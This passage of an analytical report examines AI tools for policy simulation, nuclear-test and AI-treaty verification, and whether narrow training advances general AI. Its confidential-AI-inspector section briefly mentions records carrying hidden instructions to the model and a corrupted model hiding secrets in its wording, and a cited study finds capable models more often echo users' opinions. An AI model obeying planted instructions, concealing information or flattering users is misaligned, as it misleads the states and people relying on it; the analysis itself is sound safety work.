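Here *p_sim* and *p_real* are the probabilities of each possible path of the economy in the simulation and in reality, and *D* measures how different they are. The adjustable values φ govern how people behave, and θ governs how their choices combine to produce prices, output and debt.

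Mi and colleagues learn only household behaviour from data, because few records link the same households, firms and markets over time. They train a neural network to imitate American spending surveys from 2014 to 2018. The rest of the simulation comes from economic theory, including a standard formula for how capital and labour produce output. They adjust the theory's parameters until the simulation matches the American economy of 2015–2019, then test it on later years.

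The simulated distribution of household consumption in 2020–2024 overlapped with the real one by 94.9%. This figure overstates the model's predictive ability, because the model starts from what each household was already spending and predicts only the change. A policy simulator has to predict changes, and this model predicted them for individual households only slightly better than assuming the average change for everyone. That assumption would give an error of 1 on the paper's scale, while the model's error was 0.88 for spending and 0.94 for working hours.

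The model tracked the level of the economy's total output better than a conventional economic model did, but was no better at predicting yearly growth. It missed the 2020 contraction, but reproduced the fall in output and consumption once the researchers entered the drop in working hours. Language models that used the simulator to choose taxes achieved 10.29% higher output during a simulated epidemic than language models without it. This gain was in the simulated economy, so it doesn't show that the taxes would work in a real one. Mi and colleagues say that their policy comparisons don't identify real causal effects.

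The framework meets some of the requirements for a shared target. The data are mostly public, and a team could test a new household model while keeping the rest of the framework unchanged. But *D* isn't yet a single agreed score. Mi and colleagues use separate measures for individuals, groups and the whole economy, so two teams could both claim to be ahead on different measures.

A more serious problem is that the real economy has followed only one path, and most policies were never tried. The United States had no national carbon tax between 2014 and 2025, so two simulators could match every figure from those years and still predict completely different effects for a carbon tax. Fitting history is therefore another form of matching averages, and the Lucas critique applies to it. The framework could serve as shared software, but the target should be the measured effects of many policies.

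### What a CASP for policy would need

The equivalent of CASP's unpublished protein structures is a policy trial whose result nobody knows yet. Published trials are unsuitable because a model may have been trained on them. In a test by Shao and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5.5 recognised one of their published experiments in all 20 attempts, although it couldn't reproduce the key figure.

Reforms that reach some places before others could also supply cases. Suppose a government introduces the insulation grant in 20 counties in January 2028 and in another 20 a year later, drawing lots to decide which counties go first. In December 2027, each team would register a forecast of the difference between the two groups at the end of the first year. The organisers would keep the forecasts sealed until then so officials couldn't react to them. Where a government doesn't draw lots, the organisers would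 have to estimate what would have happened without the reform, and errors in that estimate would make the scores less reliable.

The trials have to be large. A trial needs more than about 540 people in each group to show that a prediction is within 0.10 standard deviations of the truth, even if the prediction is perfect. That margin is about five percentage points on a typical yes-or-no question. A margin of 0.20 requires about 136 people in each group. In the archive of survey experiments, 63% of the comparisons were too imprecise to test predictions to within the 0.10 margin.

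The contest should also include an entry that always predicts no effect. Many policies do very little, so this entry would often be close. GPT-4 came within 0.20 standard deviations on 58 of 156 comparisons in the archive, but predicting zero would also have come within that range on 42 of those 58. The other 16 are better evidence that GPT-4's predictions reflected something about the policies, since a simulator that ignored the policies would have gotten only one or two such comparisons right.

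If the better of two simulators comes closer to the truth in 70% of trials, the organisers of the contest would need about 50 independent trials to have an 80% chance of a statistically clear result. If it comes closer in only 60% of trials, they would need about 200.

A targeted program could afford survey experiments. At $5 a participant, 50 experiments with 1,080 people each would cost $270,000. Teams could practise on SocSci210, a dataset built from 210 experiments with 400,491 participants. *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, by Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, introduced the dataset and showed that fine-tuning on it improved predictions even for studies the model had never seen. But surveys mostly measure what people say they would do, so the organisers would also need field trials, which cost far more and can take years. They could ask governments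 and charities that already run such trials to hold back the results until teams have submitted their forecasts.

Parts of such a contest already exist. Since 2020, the Social Science Prediction Platform has collected people's forecasts of research results before the researchers publish them, and simulators could answer the same questions. The test of GPT-4 on unpublished experiments used results the model could not have seen in training, but it was a single study, not a regular contest with many teams.

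Treaties would be the hardest policies to include, because nobody assigns them at random and few are alike. A contest could still test simulators on the parts of a treaty that affect ordinary people. If two countries were considering a joint fuel tax, for example, trials of higher fuel prices could show whether a simulator correctly predicts how much less people drive, but not whether either government would keep the tax once voters complained.

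## Verification of agreements

States rarely take each other's word that they are keeping to an agreement about weapons or dangerous technology. Verification involves three jobs. Suppose two countries agree to limit the size of AI training runs. Each has to find the other's large data centres, perhaps with satellites. Inspectors then have to check whether any training run there exceeded the limit, without learning the owner's other secrets. And if meters attached to the computers record how they are used, both countries need proof that the meters work as claimed.

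### Listening for nuclear tests

Detection from outside has the best data, because seismologists have been recording earthquakes and nuclear explosions for decades. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) has built a worldwide network that detects waves in the ground, sea and air and samples the air for radioactive material. CTBTO (2026) reported that 307 of 337 planned facilities were certified and operating. The treaty is not yet in force, because nine of the 44 states that must ratify it haven't done so.

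Computers first group signals from different stations into possible events, but they often combine unrelated signals. Human analysts later reject more than 58% of the events on the automatic list. In *Expert-Guided Class-Conditional Goodness-of-Fit Scores for Interpretable Classification with Informative Missingness*, Cohen, Steinberg and colleagues (2026) trained models to recognise these false events, using 587,407 events from 2013 to 2023.

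Their main idea was to use the stations that detected nothing. Suppose three distant stations record signals that fit an earthquake in Peru, but a sensitive station in Bolivia records none. The automatic system ignores the silent station, whereas an analyst would conclude that the earthquake probably didn't happen. Cohen and colleagues therefore estimated how likely each station was to detect an event of a given size and location, and scored each event on how well the whole pattern of signals and silences fitted. They then compared how many false events each model could reject while keeping 95% of the real ones:

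| Information the model used | False events rejected |
|---|---|
| Depth, magnitude and number of stations | 30.2% |
| The same, plus the timing and strength of the signals | 34.6% |
| The same, plus which stations did and didn't detect the event | 59.2% |
| A more complex model with all of this and the raw station records | 71.7% |

The test year contained 61,658 events. If about 42% were real, as in the full dataset, the best model would save analysts from checking about 26,000 false events but would also discard about 1,300 real ones. A small secret test could easily be among those 1,300, so it would be safer to use the model to decide which events analysts check first. The model can also help analysts find their own mistakes. In an earlier conference abstract, Cohen and colleagues report that many of the low-scoring events analysts had kept needed important corrections to their data.

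Telling explosions from earthquakes is a separate task. In March 2024 Eos, an earth science magazine, described a statistical method that correctly classified 99% of explosions and 98% of earthquakes in data from the western United States. It also identified North Korean nuclear tests that older methods had missed, though it misclassified a couple of explosions as earthquakes. *Global Nuclear Explosion Discrimination Using a Convolutional Neural Network* reports a neural network that found over 95% of the signals in its validation data, despite being trained on few recordings of nuclear tests. To get more recordings, Barama and Kong (2025), in *Limits of explosion discrimination for monitoring efforts with machine learning*, also used old analogue seismograms.

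A seismic detection model that is accurate in one region may be less accurate in another. Sidik, also writing in Eos, describes a 2026 model that detected weak seismic signals well but did worse outside the areas it was trained on, mainly for the slower type of wave. This matters for verification because a state planning a secret test can choose a place where nobody has recorded an explosion before.

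### Two real alarms out of 52

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when violations are rare. Suppose a treaty covers 1,000 sites, with violations at two of them. A detector that catches 95% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of the other sites would, on average, produce about 50 false alarms and two correct ones.

| | Sites | Expected alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking the treaty | 2 | 1.9 |
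| Complying | 998 | 49.9 |
| Total | 1,000 | 51.8 |

Only about 2 of the 52 alarms are real, so a government that treated every alarm as proof would be wrong 96% of the time. Earthquakes pose the same problem on a larger scale. If a network recorded 25,000 earthquakes in a year, a method that classified 98% of them correctly would still misclassify 500 as explosions.

A second check helps a lot if its errors are unrelated to those of the first. If a different instrument with the same error rates examined the 52 flagged sites, it would flag about 1.8 of the violators and 2.5 of the others, and more than 40% of the remaining alarms would be real. But if a legal mining blast can set off both instruments, the second check helps much less.

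Somebody also has to decide how strong the evidence must be before the system raises an alarm. Koermer, Carmichael and Williams (2024), in *Bayesian Event Categorization Matrix Approach for Explosion Monitoring*, built this choice into a classifier, so that its users can reduce either missed explosions or false alarms. If missing an explosion is *k* times as bad as a false alarm, the system should raise an alarm whenever the probability of an explosion is above

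1 / (1 + k)

A state that thinks a missed explosion is 49 times as bad as a false alarm would want an alarm whenever the probability of an explosion is at least 2%. A state that expects to be the one accused might consider the two errors equally bad and want no alarm below 50%. At a probability of 20%, they would disagree about whether to raise an alarm even if they agreed about the evidence. Better AI would not resolve that disagreement, so the treaty has to specify the threshold.

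### The disputed test of June 2020

In February 2026 the United States accused China of carrying out a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020. An American official put its magnitude at about 2.75, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*. China called the accusation entirely unfounded.

CTBTO's network had detected two very small events that day, 12 seconds apart. The network can identify explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more. These events were far below that level, so CTBTO said it could not determine their cause from its data alone. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* also found nothing conclusive for or against the accusation.

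The American official also said that China had hidden the test by decoupling. StratNews Global explains that this means exploding a device inside a large underground chamber to weaken the shock wave that reaches the surrounding rock. If true, this is an example of a violator adapting to the detector. Better software might lower the 500-tonne limit somewhat, but it can't recover information that the signals don't contain.

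Developers can at least avoid making it easier for violators to adapt. Cohen and colleagues deliberately excluded an event's location from their final classifier, although location would have helped predict which events were real. If the classifier learned to dismiss events in a certain region, that region would become a good place for a secret test.

### A confidential AI inspector

Sometimes the evidence that would prove compliance is secret. A country might be willing to prove that it never trained a model above the agreed limit, but not to show a rival its code. Cryptographers have partial solutions. A zero-knowledge proof lets one party prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else, and multi-party computation lets several parties calculate a result from their combined data without showing it to each other. Both methods work only for questions that a computer can answer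 by an exact calculation, so they can't be used to judge whether 40,000 emails suggest that engineers hid a training run.

*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible with Cryptography* (Shumailov et al., 2025) proposes using a capable AI model as the trusted third party. The system would limit the model's inputs and outputs, control where information can flow, and keep nothing after the task is finished. The paper shows that this approach can already solve some simple classic problems in cryptography, but it is mainly an argument for developing the approach. Unlike cryptographic protection, this protection depends partly on the model behaving as expected and not only on mathematics.

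To use such a system for a treaty, two states would agree on a model, a list of questions and a computer with no outside connection. Both would load their records onto the computer. The model would read everything, request any files that seemed to be missing, and answer each question with "kept", "broken" or "can't tell". The states would then erase the model's working memory and all the records. Forethought also proposes having the model report how good its access was and whether anyone had tried to mislead it.

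The states have to limit the number of questions as well as the form of the answers. One yes-or-no answer reveals very little, but 20 can pick out one possibility from a million. A state that could choose new questions after each answer might work out the exact size of its rival's largest model. A written report would be riskier, because a corrupted model could hide secrets in its choice of words.

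Each side has to trust different parts of the arrangement:

| Who | What they must trust | What happens if they are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The state under inspection | The computer can't send data out, and no copy survives | A rival gets its secrets |
| The state receiving the verdict | The records are genuine and complete, and don't contain hidden instructions to the model | A violation passes as compliance |
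| Both | The computer is running the agreed model, and the model is competent and neutral | The verdict may be wrong in either direction |

Erasure is hard to prove, because an empty disk doesn't show that nobody made a copy. The states could destroy the computer in front of witnesses, but they would still have to be sure that it hadn't transmitted anything beforehand.

Knowing that the records are complete may be even harder. A state could give the inspector a consistent set of false logs and keep the real ones elsewhere. Forethought suggests building a prototype that tries to tell whether its environment is real or counterfeit, and measuring how often it succeeds. The inspector could also compare records that are hard to falsify together, such as computer logs, electricity bills and staff rotas.

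*NDAI Agreements* (2025), by Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, analyses a similar problem in business. An inventor can't sell an idea without describing it, but an investor who hears the description could take the idea. In the paper's economic model, AI agents examine the idea inside a secure part of a computer chip that outside software can't read, and either pay for it or reveal nothing. The inventor can safely disclose everything if the idea is worth less than the chip's security can protect. If it is worth more, the inventor does best to disclose only part of it. Capping what the agents can spend preserves most of the benefit even if they sometimes make mistakes.

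The result about value is discouraging for arms control because a state would spend far more to get a rival's weapon designs than it costs to break into a secure chip, whereas a company's accounts may be worth less than that cost. Governments would therefore have reason to show an AI inspector only part of what it needs. Forethought considers confidential verification technologically difficult because the most useful versions need very high reliability. It tentatively suggests legal audits, financial audits and supply chain checks as early uses, though funders would have to consider that a cartel could use the same confidentiality.

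### Proving what a monitoring device does

A monitoring device is only useful if the state being monitored can't secretly alter it and the state doing the monitoring can't secretly use it to spy. Both states can read the software, but people miss errors, and tests cover only some of the possible inputs. A device that accepts a 64-bit message can receive about 18 billion billion different messages, which would take almost 600 years to test at a billion per second.

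A mathematical proof about a program can cover every case. In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude, Anthropic's language model, had written proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, sometimes after fixing bugs it had found. A computer can check every step of these proofs. Writing such proofs has historically taken experts years, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). Proving the correctness of seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

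Formal proofs about software suit rivals well because neither side has to trust whoever wrote them. A state that suspects the AI that wrote a proof, or the company behind it, can run its own proof checker. Writing these proofs also meets most of the conditions that made AlphaFold possible. There is plenty of software to practise on, a checker accepts or rejects each proof quickly, and proving something about a program doesn't change how it behaves.

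However, a proof covers only the property it states. One of Anthropic's examples concerns a library for a type of chip called RISC-V. The proof rules out memory-error crashes in test programs built from the library, but only for inputs up to a set size and only when the programs run one sequence of instructions at a time. Similarly, a proof that a meter never crashes wouldn't show that it counts correctly, since a meter that always reported zero might never crash.

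Other weaknesses lie outside the software. Someone might install a different program from the one in the proof, or the chip might contain a hidden circuit. Someone could also deceive the sensor, for example by placing a photograph of an empty room in front of a working camera. Proofs can therefore remove one way of cheating, but the device still needs seals, inspections and hardware that both sides trust.

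### Agreements about AI itself

An agreement to limit AI training would need all three kinds of verification. Satellites can help find a large data centre, but the building looks the same from above whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. A training run on 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second and used at 40% of capacity, would pass a limit of 10²⁵ operations after about 29 days. To tell whether a run had passed the limit, inspectors would need to know what the chips were doing, for how long, and whether runs that looked separate were really parts of one.

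*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check compliance. One uses security features built into the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programs. If the methods were fully independent and each had a 40% chance of catching a secret training run, the chance that at least one would catch it is 1 − 0.6⁶, or about 95%. In practice their failures may be related, since a state that can corrupt a chip factory may also be able to intimidate the staff of a data centre.

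*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting a separate processor beside the AI chips and sealing both inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. The processor would check how the chips were used and could enforce limits on training. Its design would be open so that every party could examine it. Owners could update the rules if an agreement changed.

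These proposals are not ready for a treaty. Baker and colleagues think states could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI with confidence, but they warned that many of the necessary technologies had yet to be built or stress-tested. Forethought's *Sketches* still lists a more basic research question: whether anyone can demonstrate exactly what code is running on a computer in the same room as both parties. Doing this for a data centre with thousands of chips in another country would be much harder. Whistleblower programs and interviews need less new technology, so they could probably start sooner. New chips with built-in checks would take longer to have an effect, because data centres would still contain older chips that lack the checks.

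This helps explain a low forecast for a US-China treaty enforced by cryptographic checks. But a targeted program could work on the missing parts before any treaty exists. It could pay one team to build a meter for a small group of chips and another to defeat it. Both teams would learn within months whether the meter worked, much sooner than by waiting for negotiations.

### Can exercises supply the missing violations?

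There are few treaties and even fewer known violations. There are no past violations of limits on AI training to learn from, so developers of verification tools have to create examples.

Simulated data can supplement scarce recordings of real tests. *Learning Event Classification in North-East China Using Augmented Data* (2025) describes a model trained partly on artificial seismograms because there were so few recordings of real explosions near North Korea's test site, and calls the early results promising. But a model trained on simulations that assume the wrong kind of rock will learn to recognise the wrong signals. *Machine learning inference of fission yields from gamma spectroscopy* (2026) applies machine learning to gamma rays from very small nuclear tests.

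Real explosions provide better evidence. American laboratories are running a series of seven underground experiments in Nevada without nuclear material. In the largest reported so far, in October 2023, they detonated 16.3 tonnes of chemical explosives in an underground chamber and measured the resulting vibrations, sound, gases and electromagnetic signals (Arena, 2025, *Explosive evidence*). On 30 September 2026 they carried out an experiment aimed at detecting decoupled explosions, the method China allegedly used. *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the data will help refine detection algorithms. Researchers know what happened in each experiment, so the labels are reliable, but a handful of chemical explosions in Nevada can't represent all types of nuclear test and rock.

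The CTBTO also stages entire inspections. Its latest exercise was scheduled for 10 October to 20 November 2026 in Namibia, with about 250 experts and 150 tonnes of equipment, according to Xinhua's *Namibia hosts first African nuclear test verification exercise* (2026). Inspectors searched about 900 square kilometres for planted sites, and Hartman (2026), in *N$150m nuclear field exercise kicks off in Erongo*, puts the cost at 150 million Namibian dollars, or very roughly US$9 million. An outside group of experts wrote the scenario, so the exercise is a blind test like CASP.

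These exercises are far too rare to train a model. The one in Namibia was the third on this scale, after the CTBTO held others in Kazakhstan in 2008 and Jordan in 2014 (CTBTO, 2025). They are also partly scripted. Summers and Bramnik explain in *On-Site Inspection Integrated Field Exercise in 2026 (IFE26)* that organisers plan events to speed up, disrupt or steer the inspectors' work so that the inspectors can try many techniques. That is sensible for training people, but success in a steered exercise is weaker evidence of how inspectors would do against a state that was trying to stop them.

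Exercises on the scale of the CTBTO's also provide too few cases to test a detector. To show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than one violation in 20, a detector would have to catch 59 staged violations in a row, because one that missed exactly one in 20 would have only a 4.8% chance (0.95⁵⁹) of doing so. Even if every exercise included ten independent violations, the CTBTO would need six exercises, and it has held three in 18 years.

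Violations are much cheaper to stage when the AI inspector reads documents. A program could buy records from companies that have closed, have a team hide evidence of a broken agreement in half of them, and pay the team for each violation the inspector misses. At $2,000 a case, 500 cases would cost $1 million. The unaltered half would be just as important, because it would show how often the inspector makes false accusations. To test the inspector against violators who adapt, the organisers would let a new team study it before each round and wait until the round was over to train it on that team's methods.

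## Whether narrow tools advance AI in general

An AI inspector trained to find one hidden violation among thousands of company records would probably also get better at other long reading tasks, including some that help AI research. Work on a protective tool could therefore also speed up the development of dangerous systems. If this spillover is large enough, it cancels the head start the program was meant to give protective tools.

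### How the effect would travel

Methods spread easily from one subject to another. In 2024, researchers working on a language model for mathematics introduced GRPO, the form of reinforcement learning later used to train OpenForecaster. According to Chandak and colleagues, GRPO has been highly successful at teaching models to reason about coding and exam questions in many subjects. A method invented for forecasting could spread in the same way. For example, OpenForecaster's reward, which adds a point for a correct answer to a score for calibrated confidence, would suit any subject in which a model should guess at hard questions and state how uncertain its answers are.

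Other developers can also reuse the data. The 52,000 news questions behind OpenForecaster are public and cost about $2,200 to make. When Chandak and colleagues used them to train the small model Llama 3.1 8B, its forecasting accuracy rose by 25 percentage points. *FutureWorld* (2026) presents a live training environment where AI agents forecast real events and earn rewards based on what happens. Companies that train general models need a steady supply of tasks that a computer can grade, and the news provides new ones every day.

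Money and attention advance general AI less directly. If a negotiation assistant settled a famous dispute, investors might put more money into AI companies, which would spend some of it on their next general model. The program's own spending would matter much less. All the training runs for OpenForecaster, including those that only compared methods, took about 20,000 hours on H100 chips, which would cost about $40,000 at $2 an hour.

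A program can slow general AI only by drawing skilled people away from it. Suppose a program hires 20 engineers from AI companies that employ 4,000 people on similar work. If progress were proportional to staff, a year of the program would delay general AI by about two days. The program would cause no delay if the engineers would otherwise have worked in banking. It might speed up general AI if they later took new skills back to an AI company.

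Narrow and general systems also share designs and hardware. AlphaFold 2 relies on attention, a technique developed earlier for language models that translate text, to work out which parts of its input are relevant to each other. Designs developed for narrow tools could also be used in general models. A program's chip orders help pay for new factories, but during a shortage they leave fewer chips for training general models.

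### Forethought's rule for weighing spillover

Forethought calls automated negotiation tools "peripheral to core AI progress". It thinks they could speed up the arrival of advanced AI only by adding to hype and investment, and delay it only by drawing talented people away from other AI work. It expects the net effect to be very small, so a well-chosen tool's other effects would matter more.

Forethought thinks some applications could advance AI in general. For example, automating research in one field may help people automate research in another. In such cases, Forethought would weigh the benefit of having the tool earlier against how much better prepared the world would be if nobody pursued the tool and advanced AI therefore came later.

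Suppose that having a verification tool a year earlier lowers the chance of a catastrophe by 0.5 percentage points, and that each extra month of preparation before advanced AI lowers it by 0.2 points. Building the tool then reduces the overall risk only if the work brings advanced AI forward by less than two and a half months. If it brings advanced AI forward by a week, the lost preparation raises the chance of a catastrophe by about 0.05 points, and the tool is well worth building. If it brings advanced AI forward by three months, the increase is 0.6 points, and the tool does more harm than good.

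Forethought adds that the answer may change, because going without useful applications will do more harm as AI takes over more of what matters in the world. It also acknowledges that people disagree about how bad faster AI progress would be. The comparison is sensible, but it depends on a number that nobody has measured. Calling a tool peripheral requires judging what it has in common with the rest of AI, and people may be bad at that.

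### The case against trusting that judgement

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) makes the strongest published case that narrow tools advance AI in general. The paper is about AI safety research, but its argument also applies to coordination tools. Researchers often defend a project by explaining why the ability it improves is separate from general capability. Ren and colleagues found that arguments for the opposite conclusion sound equally convincing, and that it is hard to predict which abilities will turn out to be separate.

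So they measured it. They took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, and gave each model a single capability score:

capability = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

Each *z* is how far the model scored above or below the average model on one test. The weights *w* are the ones that spread the models out as much as possible, given a fixed overall size for the weights. The result, called the first principal component, accounted for 70.8% of the variation in the scores. Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability and by their results on various safety benchmarks, and compared the rankings. Identical rankings give a correlation of 100%, unrelated ones about 0, and reversed ones −100%.

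| What the benchmark tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Understanding long passages | 88.8% |
| Recognising what is ethical in everyday situations | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| Answering graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
| Winning people's votes against another model | 62.1% |
| Treating groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
| Not repeating the user's opinion back to them | −66.8% |

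For comparison, the ordinary capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other, so several of the safety benchmarks correlated with general capability about as strongly as a capability test would. A company could train a bigger model, score higher on these benchmarks and advertise the result as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

Ren and colleagues also think that scalable oversight, a protective field meant to help people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, has drifted into general AI research. Researchers in the field often test their methods on the long passages and science questions in the table, and Ren and colleagues argue that many of these methods are really ways of getting more answers right. A program for negotiation or forecasting tools could drift in the same direction, because one way to build a better negotiator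 is to build a model that is more capable in general.

Work on forecasting tools looks especially likely to advance AI in general because people score forecasts with Brier scores. Across language models answering general knowledge questions, Ren and colleagues found a 95.5% correlation between Brier scores and accuracy. The correlation with accuracy was only 20.1% for a measure of calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right.

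A model's Brier score depends on its knowledge as well as its calibration. A model that always assigns 50% probability to its answers and is right half the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that always assigns 90% and is right nine times in ten. But the first has a Brier score of 0.25 and the second 0.09, where lower is better. A program that promised to improve its forecaster's Brier score could therefore do so by switching to a more knowledgeable general model, without learning anything about forecasting.

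### Forecasting and general scores

The forecasting record fits this account. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared language models' forecasting accuracy with their ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Models with higher ratings tended to have lower (better) Brier scores, with a correlation of −0.68. The correlation between Brier scores and the amount of computing used in training was almost the same, at −0.67, though the evidence for it was weaker. An extra 100 Arena points was associated with a Brier score about 0.03 lower, slightly more than the gap at the time between the best model and the superforecasters.

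These models date from 2024, and AI systems have since caught up with superforecasters on the benchmark, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. In 2024, Arena ratings accounted for only 47% of the variation in forecasting scores. Some of the rest was noise, and some may have been skill specific to forecasting, which a targeted program would try to improve.

### One factor behind many tests

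More recent studies, most of them with more models, also find that a single factor explains most of the differences between models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variation. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found a median correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories, not far below the 0.79 within a category. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found only one other pattern that stood out from the noise, and it barely did. The pattern was being good at acting as an agent but weak at vision and maths, which tended to be true of Anthropic's Claude models.

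Percentages like these can exaggerate how much the abilities have in common. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), principal components treat all variation as shared, even variation that comes from one benchmark's wording or answer format. But the analysis of 156 models used a method that allows for such variation, and the common factor was still large.

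A bigger problem is that models released years apart differ on almost any task, so a benchmark that covers a long period will correlate with nearly everything, as Epoch AI points out. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) tried to remove this effect by subtracting each benchmark's upward trend over time. Among 19 models on five benchmarks, this reduced the share of variation explained by the first component from 90% to 77%.

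Krakauer also thinks that AI models are becoming more specialised. On a set of four benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 64% among those released after September 2024, when models that reason at length before answering began to appear. Such a shift would favour efforts to improve one skill alone. But the later group contained only four models, and unrelated scores from so few could easily produce a figure as high as 64%, so the comparison is weak evidence either way.

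Krakauer's other evidence for specialisation is that once the common factor is removed, most pairs of benchmarks correlate negatively, with an average of −0.24. Removing the factor produces much of this negative correlation by itself, because the five benchmarks have almost equal weights in it. What remains of each model's scores must therefore add up to roughly zero, so a model that is above average on one benchmark has to be below average on others. Five numbers that vary equally and always add up to zero have an average correlation of −0.25, whether or not any model is specialised.

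### Why rising together isn't the same as transfer

These correlations don't show that training a model in one skill improves the others. Suppose a company releases five models, each trained on twice as much text as the last. Their chemistry scores are 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80, and their French scores are 45, 55, 65, 75 and 85. The scores correlate perfectly because more text improved both. If the company now trains the first model further, on chemistry alone, its French score may stay at 45.

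Psychologists have argued about the same thing in people for a century. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and in 1904 Charles Spearman proposed that a single general intelligence lay behind this pattern. Others, such as Godfrey Thomson, replied that it could appear without a single cause, for example if the tests drew on overlapping samples of many small abilities. Krakauer applies this distinction to AI. Language models learn from much the same internet text, and companies aim at the same well-known benchmarks, so the models' scores could rise together with or without a general ability behind them.

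Such figures can mislead. In the table above, the more capable models were more likely to repeat a user's opinion back, but it does not follow that training a model to do this would make it better at maths.

So *Safetywashing* gives funders a reason to doubt that a skill is separate from general capability, but it doesn't estimate how much building a tool for that skill would advance AI in general. A high correlation between the skill and general capability may even mean that a program is harmless but pointless, if general progress will deliver the skill anyway and the program's work affects nothing else.

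### What happened when researchers trained one skill

Better evidence comes from testing the same model before and after narrow training. Chandak and colleagues tested OpenForecaster on three benchmarks unrelated to the news: SimpleQA (short factual questions), GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) and MMLU-Pro (many academic subjects). They report significant improvements in calibration on all three. A developer could use the improved calibration to reduce false answers, for example by having the model say "I do not know" whenever its confidence is below 10%.

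Accuracy rose on some general benchmarks and fell on others. Forecasting training seems to have improved the model's calibration more than its knowledge.

This spillover is fairly reassuring, since Ren and colleagues found that calibration is largely separate from general capability. But it could still be harmful, because a well-calibrated AI agent can check its work or ask for help when it is probably wrong, which would make it more useful for many jobs, including AI research.

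Even within forecasting, training on one type of question helped little or not at all with another. When Chandak and colleagues trained the model on 20,000 open-ended questions, its score on other open-ended questions rose from −0.009 to 0.086, using a version of the Brier score where higher is better. Training on the same number of yes-or-no questions raised it only to 0.004. Training on open-ended questions alone didn't help with yes-or-no questions from Metaculus either. The probabilities the finished model gave to an event and to its opposite also became less logically consistent than before, by 46% on one measure.

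*FutureWorld* is more optimistic. It reports that agents got better at forecasting most subjects after eight days of training in its environment, and infers that they had become better at gathering information and reasoning in general. The breadth of the improvement does make it unlikely that the agents had just learned tricks for one kind of event. But the improvement was all in forecasting, so it can't show whether the agents would also write better code.

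Other kinds of narrow training give mixed results too. In *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Human-Inspired Reward Shaping* (2026), reinforcement learning on mathematics left scores on general reasoning and coding the same or slightly higher. In *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026), which is closer to what an AI inspector would need, a model answered questions about technical documents and an AI judge graded each answer against a list of criteria. None of the four tests below used material from those documents.

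| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science, main set | 25.2% | 33.9% |
| Graduate-level science, hardest questions | 24.2% | 32.3% |
| Competition mathematics | 50.1% | 52.9% |
| School mathematics | 84.5% | 85.4% |

The gains in science are the clearest sign of transfer in any of these studies, and they suggest that training an inspector to weigh documents might help with scientific work. But they may overstate how much the model learned. Each science question has four possible answers, so the original model did no better than guessing, and part of the gain could come from learning to give its answer in the right form. The first two rows are also not independent results, because the hardest questions are a subset of the main set.

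Chandak and colleagues hope for more spillover from forecasting to general AI abilities. They write that a strong forecaster must reason about uncertainty, look for new information efficiently and revise its beliefs correctly, which they call long-standing challenges in building general intelligence. They suggest that training forecasters on a larger scale "may lead to emergent improvements" in these abilities. A funder who wants the forecaster but not the general improvement has reason to take this possibility seriously, because we can't infer from a small model trained on 52,000 questions what a much larger effort would do.

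### An experiment that would measure it

A targeted program could test whether narrow tools advance AI in general by training two copies of one general model. It would train one copy to forecast and give the other the same amount of training on something else, such as summarising news articles, because almost any further training may change how a model behaves. The experimenters would then test both copies on coding, mathematics and AI research, and repeat the experiment with several models of different sizes.

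Suppose the forecasting copy gains 8 points in forecasting and 3 in coding, while the other copy gains 2 in coding. Forecasting training then accounts for 1 of the 3 points gained in coding. If each copy gets about half the coding questions right, the experimenters would need roughly 39,000 questions per copy to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference, or fewer if both copies answer the same questions.

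*Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) already uses much of this design for mathematics. The researchers trained models only on mathematical problems and tested them on twelve other tasks, including science, planning and work in several languages. They compared reinforcement learning with supervised training, in which a model learns to imitate worked answers, and varied the source and number of those answers. Someone would have to repeat the experiment with forecasts, negotiations and inspections in place of the mathematics.

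Even a clear gain in coding wouldn't show that a tool had made dangerous AI arrive sooner. OpenForecaster is a small model, and the companies closest to building dangerous systems already have far more capable ones. A program speeds those companies up only if it gives them a method or dataset they wouldn't soon have had anyway. The experiment therefore gives something closer to an upper limit on this kind of spillover, and it can't measure the effects of hype or hiring.

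Ren and colleagues recommend that anyone who proposes a safety benchmark report its correlation with general capability. Funders of coordination tools could ask for a more informative measure, the tool's effect on scores in a fixed set of unrelated tests, and could stop or restrict a project if that effect is large.

### Which tools carry the most risk

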